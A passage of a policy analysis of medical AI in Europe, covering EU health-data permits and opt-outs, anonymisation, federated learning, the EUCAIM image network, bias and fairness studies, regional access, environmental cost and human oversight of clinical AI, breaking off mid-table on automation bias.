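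2. The authorities check that the data are necessary and that the company has the expertise and safeguards to handle them. They have three months to issue or refuse a **data permit**, and can take three more if the case is complex. Spain and Sweden decide separately, so the company may get only half of what it asked for.
3. The authorities collect the scans from the hospitals. Once they have them, they normally have two months to make them available.
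4. The company works on the scans in a **secure processing environment**, a closed computer system. Only the people named in the permit can log in, and the system records what they do. The company brings its program to the scans and runs it there.
5. When the company wants to take out results, the authority checks that they contain no personal data. Sensitivity and specificity may leave, but patients' scans may not.

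Even if the hospitals delivered the data immediately, the company could wait five to eight months. It also pays a fee, which may include the hospitals' costs, although countries can charge universities and very small companies less. Finland has run a similar permit system since 2020, and researchers there have complained about costs and delays. Under the EHDS's simplified procedure, hospitals that a country has designated as trusted assess requests themselves. This reduces the authority's work, but the time limits total four months, one more than in the ordinary procedure.

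A company that needs only statistics, such as the number of nodules by age group, can ask for those and never see the records.

A trained model is harder to check than a table of results because it can retain traces of individual patients' data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The EHDS provisions on downloads don't mention models. The Commission must adopt detailed requirements for secure environments by March 2027 and could settle the question there.

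Permits last up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The authority must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry, which could hinder an auditor who later wants to repeat the test, but it can keep the instructions for recreating the dataset if the company asks. A company that tries to identify patients, or takes personal data out of the secure environment, faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also ban it from accessing EHDS data for up to five years.

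### The right to opt out

The EHDS doesn't require patients' consent for secondary use of their health data, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Citeline's *EU Reaches Last-Minute Agreement On Health Data Space After Tough Negotiations* describes the opt-out as controversial, and the legislators accepted it only with limits.

An opt-out affects only permits that an authority approves afterwards. If a patient opts out the day after the lung company gets a ten-year permit, the company can keep using that patient's scans until the permit ends. Countries may also pass laws that let public health bodies, or others acting for them, use the data of people who have opted out. These laws can allow this only for certain public purposes, and only if the body can't get the data in time by other means. A hospital also doesn't have to keep identifying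 details just to find and remove the record of someone who opts out.

Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities (CSNPH), an official advisory body, objects that the EHDS allows unrestricted data sharing across Europe and could undermine patients' consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Using AI in healthcare exposes patients to risks, report warns* (2026).

Access to health data under the EHDS is restricted by permits, closed environments and fines, so it is wrong to call it "unrestricted". The objection about consent is much stronger, because someone who has never heard of the EHDS can't opt out, and their silence is weak evidence of agreement. Countries must make the opt-out accessible and easy to understand, but how well it works for people such as those who are blind or have an intellectual disability will depend on each country. People with rare conditions are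 also easier to recognise in a dataset.

Researchers reply that if they had to ask everyone for consent, their data would leave out people who don't answer, who may differ from the rest. The CSNPH's own demands partly support this, because it wants developers to train AI on diverse samples and test it for bias, which they can't do for disabled people without data about them. Opt-outs can distort data in the same way if some groups use them more than others.

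Trust therefore matters to researchers as well as to patients. In June 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their records after the government announced a plan to collect data from family doctors, and the government postponed the plan. Researchers may lose some records at first when an opt-out is well publicised, but they can lose far more when a programme takes people by surprise.

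### When each part applies

The EHDS has been in force since March 2025, but very little of it applies yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists the exact dates, and Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted* explains most of what starts on them:

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General date of application. The Commission's templates for applications and permits and its technical requirements are due |
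| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most data, with permits and the opt-out. New rights for patients over their own records |
| 26 March 2031 | Compulsory exchange of images, laboratory results and discharge reports for treatment. Secondary use of the remaining data, such as genomic data |
| 26 March 2035 | Rules under which non-EU countries can join the network for secondary use |

The 2035 entry rests on Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation.

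The lung program's maker should be able to request scans from March 2029. If medical devices stay within the AI Act's scope, the maker's duty to use representative data starts in August 2028, almost eight months earlier. The company will therefore have to get data for its first version through contracts with hospitals or from a research network. The OECD advises the EU to speed up the EHDS. That would narrow the gap, but the national authorities would also need enough staff to process the applications.

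### Anonymised and pseudonymised data

Data are **anonymised** if nobody can trace them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR no longer applies to them. In **pseudonymised** data, a code replaces the name, and someone keeps a key that links codes to people. These data normally still count as personal. Under the EHDS, authorities provide anonymised data by default. They provide pseudonymised data only if the applicant shows that anonymised data would not be enough, and the applicant never gets the key.

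A pseudonymised record of a CT scan might read "patient 48213, female, born 12 May 1961, scan on 3 March 2024", and the anonymised version might read "woman in her sixties, scan in 2024".

Removing names from health records isn't enough to make them anonymous, because ordinary details can still identify people. Sex and date of birth have about 58,400 possible combinations over 80 years (2 × 365 × 80). In a town of 20,000 people, about 70% of residents would be the only one with their combination if births were spread evenly. A neighbour who knew such a resident's sex and date of birth could find their record. If the hospital shares five-year age groups instead of dates of birth, there are only 32 combinations, each shared by about 625 residents.

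Coarser data are safer but less useful. A program that estimates how fast a nodule grows needs to know whether two scans were four or 11 months apart. Hospitals can solve this problem by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates and preserves the intervals.

Linked records are harder to anonymise, partly because each added source makes a patient's record more distinctive. To find out whether a nodule was cancer, the company may have to connect the scan with a cancer registry entry made two years later, and the authority needs an identifier or code to match the two. If the authority deletes the code after linking them, nobody can add later diagnoses or warn the patient if the program finds an overlooked tumour in an old scan. The EHDS requires companies to report significant findings like this to the authority.

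Some medical images are enough on their own to identify a person. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed faces from the brain scans of 84 volunteers, and face-recognition software matched 70 of them to the right photograph. Hospitals can blur the face in a scan, but that may remove details that a program for head and neck cancer needs.

Because anonymity may not last, the EHDS treats even non-personal data sent outside the EU as highly sensitive if the patients are few or scattered, or if foreseeable technology could identify them.

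Taken literally, the academies' call for exchange of "anonymised data" is therefore narrower than the law they want to build on. It would cover statistics and simple collections of images, but leave out long-term follow-up and much research on rare diseases. They probably didn't intend this, since in their sixth recommendation they ask for privacy safeguards without specifying anonymisation. It would be more precise to ask for easy exchange of anonymised data, and for access to pseudonymised data only in secure environments.

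### Sending the model to the data

Federated learning lets developers train a model without collecting the records in one place. A coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back only the changed weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The coordinator averages them, sends out the new version and repeats the process, often many times. In the standard method, a hospital's influence depends on how much data it has:

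w = Σ (nₖ/n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight that hospital k returns, nₖ is its number of scans and n is the total across all hospitals. If hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans return weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the new weight is 0.44. The largest hospital counts for 60% of the average, so the model may work best for that hospital's patients.

Federated training has worked at a large scale. In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported using it to train a model to outline brain tumours, with scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33% better than one trained only on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. Much of this gain presumably came from having more patients, so the study shows that federated training is practical, not that it beats central training.

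It also takes more work than copying files. Every hospital needs suitable computers and staff to run them, and one slow site can delay the others. The hospitals must still code their data in the same way. A creatinine value in the wrong unit does as much harm as it would in copied data, and it is harder to find because the developer can't look at the records.

Privacy risks also remain. Researchers have reconstructed training images from participants' updates, most easily when each update is based on only a few images. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Encryption can hide each hospital's update so that the coordinator sees only the sum. Hospitals can also add random noise to their updates, which limits what anyone can learn about one patient but makes the model less accurate, often most for small groups. Neither measure stops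 a careless or hostile participant from spoiling the shared model with bad updates, and encryption makes that participant harder to identify.

### The EUCAIM cancer-image network

*Empowering cancer research in Europe* (Martí-Bonmatí, Blanquer and colleagues, 2025) describes how EUCAIM, a network whose scientific director is Martí-Bonmatí, combines federated access with central storage. A hospital can transfer its anonymised data to a central store, or keep the data on its own computers and let approved users process them there. Hospitals that keep their data must provide computing power and guarantee a minimum level of service. The central store is for hospitals that can't or don't want to do this.

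The lung program's maker could start by searching the network for chest CT scans of, say, women over 60 with lung cancer. The search returns only the number of matching patients. If there are enough, the company applies to an access committee, signs an agreement with the hospitals and works on the data through the platform. This procedure resembles that of the EHDS, and EUCAIM's founders planned from the start to connect the network to the EHDS.

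According to the European Science-Media Hub, by December 2026 the EUCAIM network had more than 60 million images from over 150,000 patients, covering nearly 20 types of cancer. It links more than 100 datasets, offers close to 100 software tools and supports more than 11 European research projects. Martí-Bonmatí, who leads the project, says that companies can also use the data to validate products for approval, which should bring them into clinical use sooner. These figures don't show whether any product has reached patients sooner or works better because of EUCAIM.

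The image count also makes the collection look bigger than it is. There are about 400 images per patient, because a single CT scan consists of hundreds of slices. The collection averages roughly 7,500 patients per type of cancer, and a rare type may have far fewer. A cancer collection probably has fewer healthy people than a screening clinic sees, so it is better for testing whether a program finds tumours than for counting its false alarms.

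The other uncertainty is what happens when EUCAIM's funding ends. *How the First Medical Imaging Cancer Atlas EUCAIM Was Populated* explains that earlier image collections were often tied to one project and available only for a limited time. One of them, EuCanImage, aimed to collect data on more than 25,000 people, according to *Data infrastructures for AI in medical imaging*. Martí-Bonmatí's *EUropean Federation for CAncer IMages* describes EUCAIM as a four-year project with 76 partners that began in January 2023, so its original term ends around the start of 2027. The plan is to continue it as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form for long-term projects run by several countries. If the EU wants to act on the sixth recommendation, keeping EUCAIM open would be an obvious and fairly cheap place to start.

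### Smaller, carefully selected datasets

The academies' proposal for research on smaller datasets has a sound statistical basis, at least for testing. Scans from one hospital resemble each other, much like the results of one doctor's patients in a cluster-randomised trial. If every hospital contributes m scans, the total of n scans is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between hospitals. Suppose ρ is 0.02. Then 10,000 scans from ten hospitals are worth about 480 independent scans, while 2,000 scans from 100 hospitals are worth about 1,450. The smaller collection gives a better estimate of how the program performs across hospitals in general. But it requires cooperation from ten times as many hospitals, so the proposal makes data sharing more important, not less.

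Smaller datasets also need records from fewer patients, and specialists have time to check each diagnosis. EUCAIM specialises in curated images, so it would be well placed to benefit from such funding.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models need training on clinical text. In 2023, Eric Lehman and colleagues compared 12 models on tasks such as answering questions about patients' notes. Fairly small models trained on clinical text did better than much larger general models given only instructions and a few examples. Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues showed that GPT-4, a general model, could beat models specially tuned for medicine on nine sets of medical questions when given well-designed instructions. However, exam questions are a poor substitute for messy hospital notes. General models have also improved a lot since 2023, so Lehman's result may no longer hold for language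 tasks.

In image analysis, developers can often use both large collections and small, carefully selected ones. RETFound, a model for eye disease that Yukun Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, first learned from 1.6 million retinal images without diagnoses. Developers could then adapt it to particular diseases with fewer labelled images than other models needed. Careful selection mattered in the second stage, but the first still required a huge collection. If the EU funded only small-data methods and neglected large shared collections, European developers might depend more on the few companies that can afford to train the underlying models. Martí-Bonmatí has warned against this dependence.

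If specialists discard every blurred image from a dataset, a program may do well in tests but fail in a busy clinic. An eye-screening program that Google tried in clinics in Thailand rejected about a fifth of the images because their quality was too low, and nurses had to retake photographs or refer patients elsewhere. A good small dataset should therefore include poor images in roughly the proportion that clinics produce them.

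## Unequal accuracy, unequal access and wider social effects

A dataset with a realistic share of blurred images may still contain hardly anyone over 80. Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that models trained on limited data can give biased results depending on a patient's sex, age or country, unless developers also validate them in other populations. Developers can also train a program to predict the wrong thing, such as a patient's future costs instead of their need for care. Even a program that is equally accurate for everyone increases inequality if only rich hospitals can use it. More varied data reduces the bias Martí-Bonmatí describes, but it doesn't solve the other two problems.

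### Bias from the training data

Training usually reduces a program's total errors across the dataset. If a group makes up 2% of the records, mistakes about that group hardly affect the total, so training does little to correct them.

In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-disease programs on 656 images of light and dark skin, and all three did worse on dark skin. Further training on the more diverse images closed the gap. Shared collections such as EUCAIM could help developers find such images. The European Science-Media Hub reports that EUCAIM also supplies related clinical and genetic data, which makes it easier to see which patients are missing from the collection.

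Some gaps in accuracy have causes other than the data, though. Dense breast tissue, for example, hides tumours from radiologists as well as software. Lower sensitivity in one group therefore does not prove that AI has made care worse for that group, and it is more useful to compare AI with care without it. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues made this comparison for chest X-rays in 2025, using five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the AI models consistently underdiagnosed groups such as women and Black patients, and did worst for Black women.

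Language models can be biased even when the medical facts are identical. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, for example as homeless or as having a high income. Across 1.7 million answers, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically justified.

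In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman took the records of 617 older people in London, swapped the sex in each, had the models summarise both versions and compared almost 30,000 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, so a social worker who read only the summaries might have given a man more help than a woman with the same needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

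Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study followed real patients. But the two models in Rickman's study came out in the same year and behaved differently, so a hospital can't assume that a product is free of bias just because it is new.

### A misleading target

The best-known case of a model predicting the wrong target comes from the United States. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that hospitals used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

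Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The program therefore underestimated their needs. At the score where hospitals began enrolling patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

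The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test against its own target would not have revealed the bias. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the target from cost alone to a mix of health and cost.

European health systems can make the same mistake even if they don't use money as the target. A program that uses past appointments to predict who will need a specialist will underestimate the needs of people who live far from a hospital or don't speak the local language. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) gives a similar warning about southern Africa, where an apparently objective measure of need may reflect who can reach a clinic and which clinics have the necessary digital systems.

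### Testing each group separately

Suppose a program looks for cancer in two groups of patients. Group A has 90% of the cancers, and the program detects 92% of them. Group B has the other 10%, and the program detects 72% of those.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Found | 1,656 | 144 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 144 | 56 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 72% | 90% |

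Group B has a tenth of the cancers but 28% of the missed ones, a disparity that the 90% average doesn't show. The average can also stay the same while accuracy for one group falls. If an update raised sensitivity in group A to 93% and lowered it in group B to 63%, the overall figure would still be 90%.

To find the gap, testers need to know which group each patient belongs to, and many European hospitals don't record ethnicity. They also need equally thorough follow-up in both groups. If patients in group B have fewer later scans, some cancers the program missed will never enter the records, and its sensitivity will look better than it is.

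The hardest requirement to meet is having enough patients. If one hospital sees only 20 cancers a year in group B, a measured sensitivity of 72% would have a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the true figure could be close to 50% or as high as in group A. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would require about 310 cancers in group B, which means screening about 52,000 people from that group if six in 1,000 have cancer.

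Developers can reach 310 much faster by collecting stored scans of confirmed cancers and including extra scans from group B. This works for measuring accuracy but not for a trial of health outcomes, which has to follow new patients. It also becomes impractical for narrow groups, such as women over 75 with a particular disability.

Testing many groups causes false alarms, just as frequent monitoring does. Even if a program works equally well for everyone, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. Testers should choose the main groups in advance and check any surprising gap in new data. They should also publish the margins of error, because "no significant difference" in a group of 20 patients is very weak evidence of equal accuracy.

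### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, evaluators have to decide what counts as equal treatment. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, but the disease is more common in group B. The share of alarms that are real then differs, as it did between screening and referred patients. It equals

sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of people who have the disease. If 2% of group A have it, 27% of alarms there are real. If 10% of group B have it, the figure is 67%. The program makes errors at the same rate in both groups, yet its alarms are much less reliable in group A.

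The developer could raise the cut-off for group A so that its alarms are as reliable as group B's, but the program would then miss more cancers in group A. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if a disease is more common in one group than in another, no program that raises false alarms can have the same sensitivity, specificity and share of real alarms in both.

The right measure of fairness depends on the decision. For cancer screening, equal sensitivity across groups is probably the most important, because a missed cancer does the most harm. For a program that allocates scarce clinic places, the same score should mean the same need in every group.

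Equality alone is also a poor goal. In the earlier example, lowering sensitivity in group A from 92% to 72% would make the program equally sensitive in both groups, but it would miss 360 more cancers. Requiring a minimum sensitivity for every group would avoid this and give developers a reason to improve results in group B. EASAC and FEAM ask for evaluation of equity and bias, but they don't specify a measure or an acceptable gap in their launch notice.

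### Using sensitive data to detect bias

A hospital can't check whether a program works equally well for different ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity. Ethnicity is one of the GDPR's "special categories" of data, which also include health, genetic data and sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits the use of these data unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, but a medical record that contains them is still health data.

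The AI Act's original exception for detecting bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a broader one, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. The new exception also covers hospitals and other deployers, and AI outside the high-risk category, if a bias is likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. A hospital could therefore use patients' ethnicity to check whether a note-taking tool makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

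The processing must be strictly necessary and meet all of these conditions, in addition to the GDPR's usual rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
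- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data weren't enough.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators extended the exception because organisations using a system can also cause bias, and because harmful bias also occurs outside high-risk systems. They also wanted providers to be able to start looking for bias before the high-risk duties apply. The lung program's maker can therefore use the exception now, although its duty to check for bias begins only in August 2028, if at all.

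For everyone else, checking for bias is voluntary, since the amendment creates no obligation to do it, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Belgium's disability council, the CSNPH, wants mandatory bias testing and centralised validation of medical AI, according to The Brussels Times. Introducing these requirements for tools outside the high-risk category would take a new law.

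The ban on sharing also makes small groups hard to study, because a single hospital has too few patients in them and, under this exception, can't send their records to another hospital or a central evaluator. Hospitals could instead each do the analysis themselves and share only totals, such as "14 of 20 cancers found", but very small totals need care because they can still identify individuals. The deletion rule is another problem, because an update may bring back a bias after the hospital has deleted the data used to detect it. Permission to use ethnicity data also doesn't help if nobody has recorded the data.

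### Richer regions, poorer regions and care "deserts"

The headline of Redacción Médica's Spanish article on the academies' report, *La IA sanitaria, capaz de crear "desiertos" de atención* (2026), warns that AI could create care "deserts" and worsen inequalities between patients in Europe. A care desert is an area where people can't get the treatment they need within a reasonable distance or time.

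AI could make access to care more unequal. A large city hospital can spread the cost of connecting a program to its record system over many more patients than a rural one can. If better equipment also attracts staff, the rural hospital may find it even harder to recruit. A health service might also close a local clinic because patients can now use an app, which would hurt the many people who can't use it. According to Eurostat, 56% of people in the EU had at least basic digital skills in 2023, ranging from 28% in Romania to 83% in the Netherlands.

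Poorer hospitals may also get less protection from bad software. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to run these checks. The data are American and date from 2023, but some EU hospitals also lack data specialists.

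None of this makes deserts inevitable, because places short of doctors also have the most to gain from software that does some of a specialist's work. There is good evidence that software can do this. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 young Americans with diabetes who were due for an eye examination. Everyone offered an immediate AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it. In the control group, who were referred to an eye specialist and told why screening matters, only 22% had an examination within six months.

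AI has been studied on a larger scale in tuberculosis screening. In 2021, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues compared five AI programs with radiologists on chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Bangladesh, and all five did better. According to Wits University, a South African programme that includes AI-assisted X-rays had screened more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by late 2024, but this figure doesn't measure whether their health improved.

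AI also can't provide the treatment that should follow a diagnosis. In Wolf's trial, about a third of the young people with an abnormal AI result didn't see an eye specialist. The share would presumably be higher in a region without specialists. A health service that installs AI screening there therefore also has to pay for transport or visiting doctors, or the diagnoses won't lead to treatment.

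Software that works in a rich region may also fail in a poor one. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Zhuang, 2025) reviews studies from 2022 to 2025 and finds that health AI from richer countries is spreading to poorer ones, but with problems. Similar problems can arise within the EU if developers train on data from a few well-equipped university hospitals. If the Commission wants AI to narrow regional gaps, it could fund testing and installation in underserved regions first, instead of waiting for the market to supply them.

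### Environmental footprint

David Ríos Insua told Europa Press that energy use is his main concern about AI's environmental footprint, since some new data centres are building their own power stations. There is little research on the footprint of medical AI specifically. *Environmental impacts of artificial intelligence in health care* found studies of AI in healthcare, of sustainable AI and of sustainable healthcare, but few that covered all three.

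The best measurement of a single use of AI comes from Google, which reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of CO₂-equivalent emissions. Imogen Tennison and colleagues estimated the 2019 footprint of England's National Health Service (NHS), including its supply chain, at 25 million tonnes. If English family doctors used ten such prompts at each of their roughly 370 million appointments a year, the emissions would be about 110 tonnes, or 0.0004% of the NHS's 2019 footprint.

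This estimate is very uncertain. Google's figure excludes training and is reduced to account for the clean electricity the company buys. With an average American power supply, the emissions would be roughly three times as high. Summarising a whole consultation or running a long chain of reasoning also takes much more energy than a median prompt. Even if the estimate is 100 times too low, the result is still below 0.05%.

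AI's effect on the rest of medicine could matter more for the climate than the energy its software uses. An MRI examination uses very roughly 10 to 20 kilowatt-hours, as much as 40,000 to 80,000 median AI prompts. A program that causes many unnecessary scans is therefore bad for the climate even if its software is efficient, while one that prevents them may reduce emissions overall. Hospitals would learn more about this effect by counting extra tests than by measuring the energy used per case.

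### What duties to future generations would change

The third recommendation covers effects on society, other parts of the world and future generations, as well as the responsibilities of institutions. Traditional medical ethics is mostly about individual patients. A doctor should respect the patient's wishes, help, avoid harm and treat people fairly. These principles don't settle whether a hospital should buy a program that helps its own patients but makes the region dependent on one supplier.

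Hospitals also have difficulty assessing AI's global effects. *Navigating the global politics of artificial intelligence and healthcare* describes an "opaque, transnational value chain" along which AI can worsen health inequities. A hospital in Vienna can measure whether a program works for its own patients, but it can hardly check the conditions under which people mined the metals for the servers or labelled the training images.

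The Commission's expert group on AI had already written in its 2019 ethics guidelines that AI should benefit all human beings, "including future generations". The guidelines are voluntary and don't explain how much weight those generations should get.

One way to give them more weight is to lower the discount rate, which health economists use to value future benefits less than present ones. At a rate of r, a benefit in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its value. NICE, which assesses health technologies for England, normally uses 3.5% a year but allows 1.5% in some cases. A year of healthy life gained 50 years from now counts for 0.18 of one gained today at the 3.5% rate, and 0.48 at the 1.5% rate.

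The choice of discount rate can change which system a hospital should buy. Suppose two systems cost the same. The first gains 100 healthy years of life now. The second gains only 60 now, but stores its data in an open format from which researchers will gain another 100 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the second system is worth 78 healthy years today, so the hospital should buy the first. At 1.5%, the second is worth 108, so the hospital should buy that one instead.

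The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can confidently forecast the second system's benefits in 50 years. Most medical software will be obsolete within a decade. Its lasting effects are more likely to come from emissions, data archives and dependence on a supplier that later raises its prices. A hospital can deal with some of these without a forecast, for instance by requiring the ability to export its data and change supplier. EU procurement law already lets public hospitals award bids points for environmental and social qualities linked to what they are buying.

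A notified body cannot refuse to certify the lung program on the ground that it would harm future generations. The EU would have to change the law to allow this, and assessors would then need a way to measure such harm. This would be a poor use of their time because there are so few of them.

The third recommendation, as worded in EASAC's launch notice, is too general to decide a real case. Two hospitals could follow it and buy different systems, and neither could show that the other was wrong. To be usable, an updated framework would have to state which long-term effects a buyer must consider, over how many years, and how much present benefit the buyer may give up for them.

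## Human oversight, staff training and everyday clinical work

The academies' fourth recommendation covers practical obstacles to using AI in everyday clinical work. EASAC wants the integration of AI into daily routines to focus on usability and patient safety. The seventh recommendation covers training, which EASAC wants to be interdisciplinary and to continue throughout people's careers. The launch notice gives no budget or number of training hours.

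Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that AI should empower health professionals and never replace them, and that all European countries agree on this. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had made the same point in her State of the Union speech two weeks before the launch, according to Euronews' *‘We need AI for health’ done in a European way* (2026). In an older interview with FEAM, Martí-Bonmatí said that no AI solution will have a real impact unless doctors are involved.

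The working group calls for strict human oversight of high-risk medical AI, assuming that care is safer when a person checks the output. This is sometimes true, but in several studies the check added little or even made results worse.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to *Article 14*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to ignore or overrule the output, and to stop the system.

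Hospitals have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. For the lung program, both duties start in August 2028 if medical devices stay within the Act's scope.

In practice, a radiologist who oversees the lung program needs four things:

- **Time.** If the radiologist reads 60 scans a day, the program marks three spots on each, and each mark takes 20 seconds to check, the checking takes an hour. A hospital that bought the program to save time may not have planned for that hour.
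- **Information.** The radiologist needs to see where the suspicious spot is, the patient's earlier scans, and how well the program works for patients like this one.
- **Competence.** Only someone who can read the scan without help can tell when the program is wrong.
- **Authority.** If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, tired staff will accept too often.

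The EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require a person to check every result. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

The duty on **AI literacy**, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, already applies to all AI systems, including note-taking tools. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development. The EU's recitals explain that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Employers no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

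The stricter rule for overseers is almost two years away. Until then, a hospital could probably meet its AI Act training duty with a short online course. That is reasonable for a receptionist who uses a scheduling program, but too little for a radiologist overseeing cancer detection. The academies' seventh recommendation therefore asks for considerably more than the law does.

### Three ways to divide the work

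How much a human check can achieve depends on which cases the person sees, and when.

| Arrangement | What the doctor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | Examines every case, with AI adding marks or warnings | The doctor may search less carefully |
| AI sorts cases first | Examines cases in an order, or with a thoroughness, that depends on the AI's score | Patients with wrongly low scores wait longer or get less attention |
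| AI decides alone within limits | Examines only the cases that AI passes on | Nobody sees what the AI missed |

Germany's breast screening programme has tested a form of the first arrangement on a large scale. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on about 260,000 women whose radiologists used AI. A warning appeared if a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the program rated it highly suspicious. The radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 3,959 warnings, and 204 of the women in those 1,077 cases had breast cancer.

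The radiologists caught far fewer of the program's misses than it caught of theirs. Of the mammograms the program had labelled normal, they sent 8,032 for further discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. However, seeing the "normal" label may have made the radiologists less attentive, and neither cancer count includes cases that both missed.

MASAI used a risk score to sort mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists. In emergencies, sorting mainly saves time. Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested software that detects large blood clots on brain scans and sends alerts to the stroke team's phones. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients, treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner with the software. Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that flagging urgent patients on a radiologist's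 worklist is one of AI's tangible benefits. But prioritizing flagged patients moves others down the list, so someone whose clot the software misses could wait longer than before.

The EU already allows AI to make decisions alone for some tasks. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it finds nothing abnormal. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients in Denmark. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, or 99%, whereas the radiologists' original reports had identified 72%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who may have left out findings that didn't matter for the patient.

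This caution meant that ChestLink also passed most of the normal images on to a radiologist. It would have signed off only 130 X-rays, about one in 12, of which ten were abnormal and one showed a critical finding. A hospital considering the product would have to weigh a fairly small saving in work against a small number of misses that no doctor would see.

### When a human check helps

A person who reviews AI results can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. If the AI alone has sensitivity s, the reviewer finds a share r of the cancers it missed, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share d of those it found, the combined sensitivity is

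s(1 − d) + (1 − s)r

The more cancers an AI program finds, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its sensitivity. Suppose a program finds 900 of 1,000 cancers, and a reviewer spots 30% of the 100 it missed but dismisses 5% of the 900 it found. The reviewer adds 30 cancers and loses 45, so the two together find 885, 15 fewer than the program alone. To raise the total, the reviewer would have to dismiss fewer than 3.3% of the program's correct findings. If the program found 990 of the 1,000 cancers and the reviewer still spotted 30% of those it missed, the limit would be 0.3%.

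This calculation leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who loses a few cancers but prevents hundreds of needless biopsies may still be worth having.

#### Automation bias

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much wrong advice influences radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard risk categories and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

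| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

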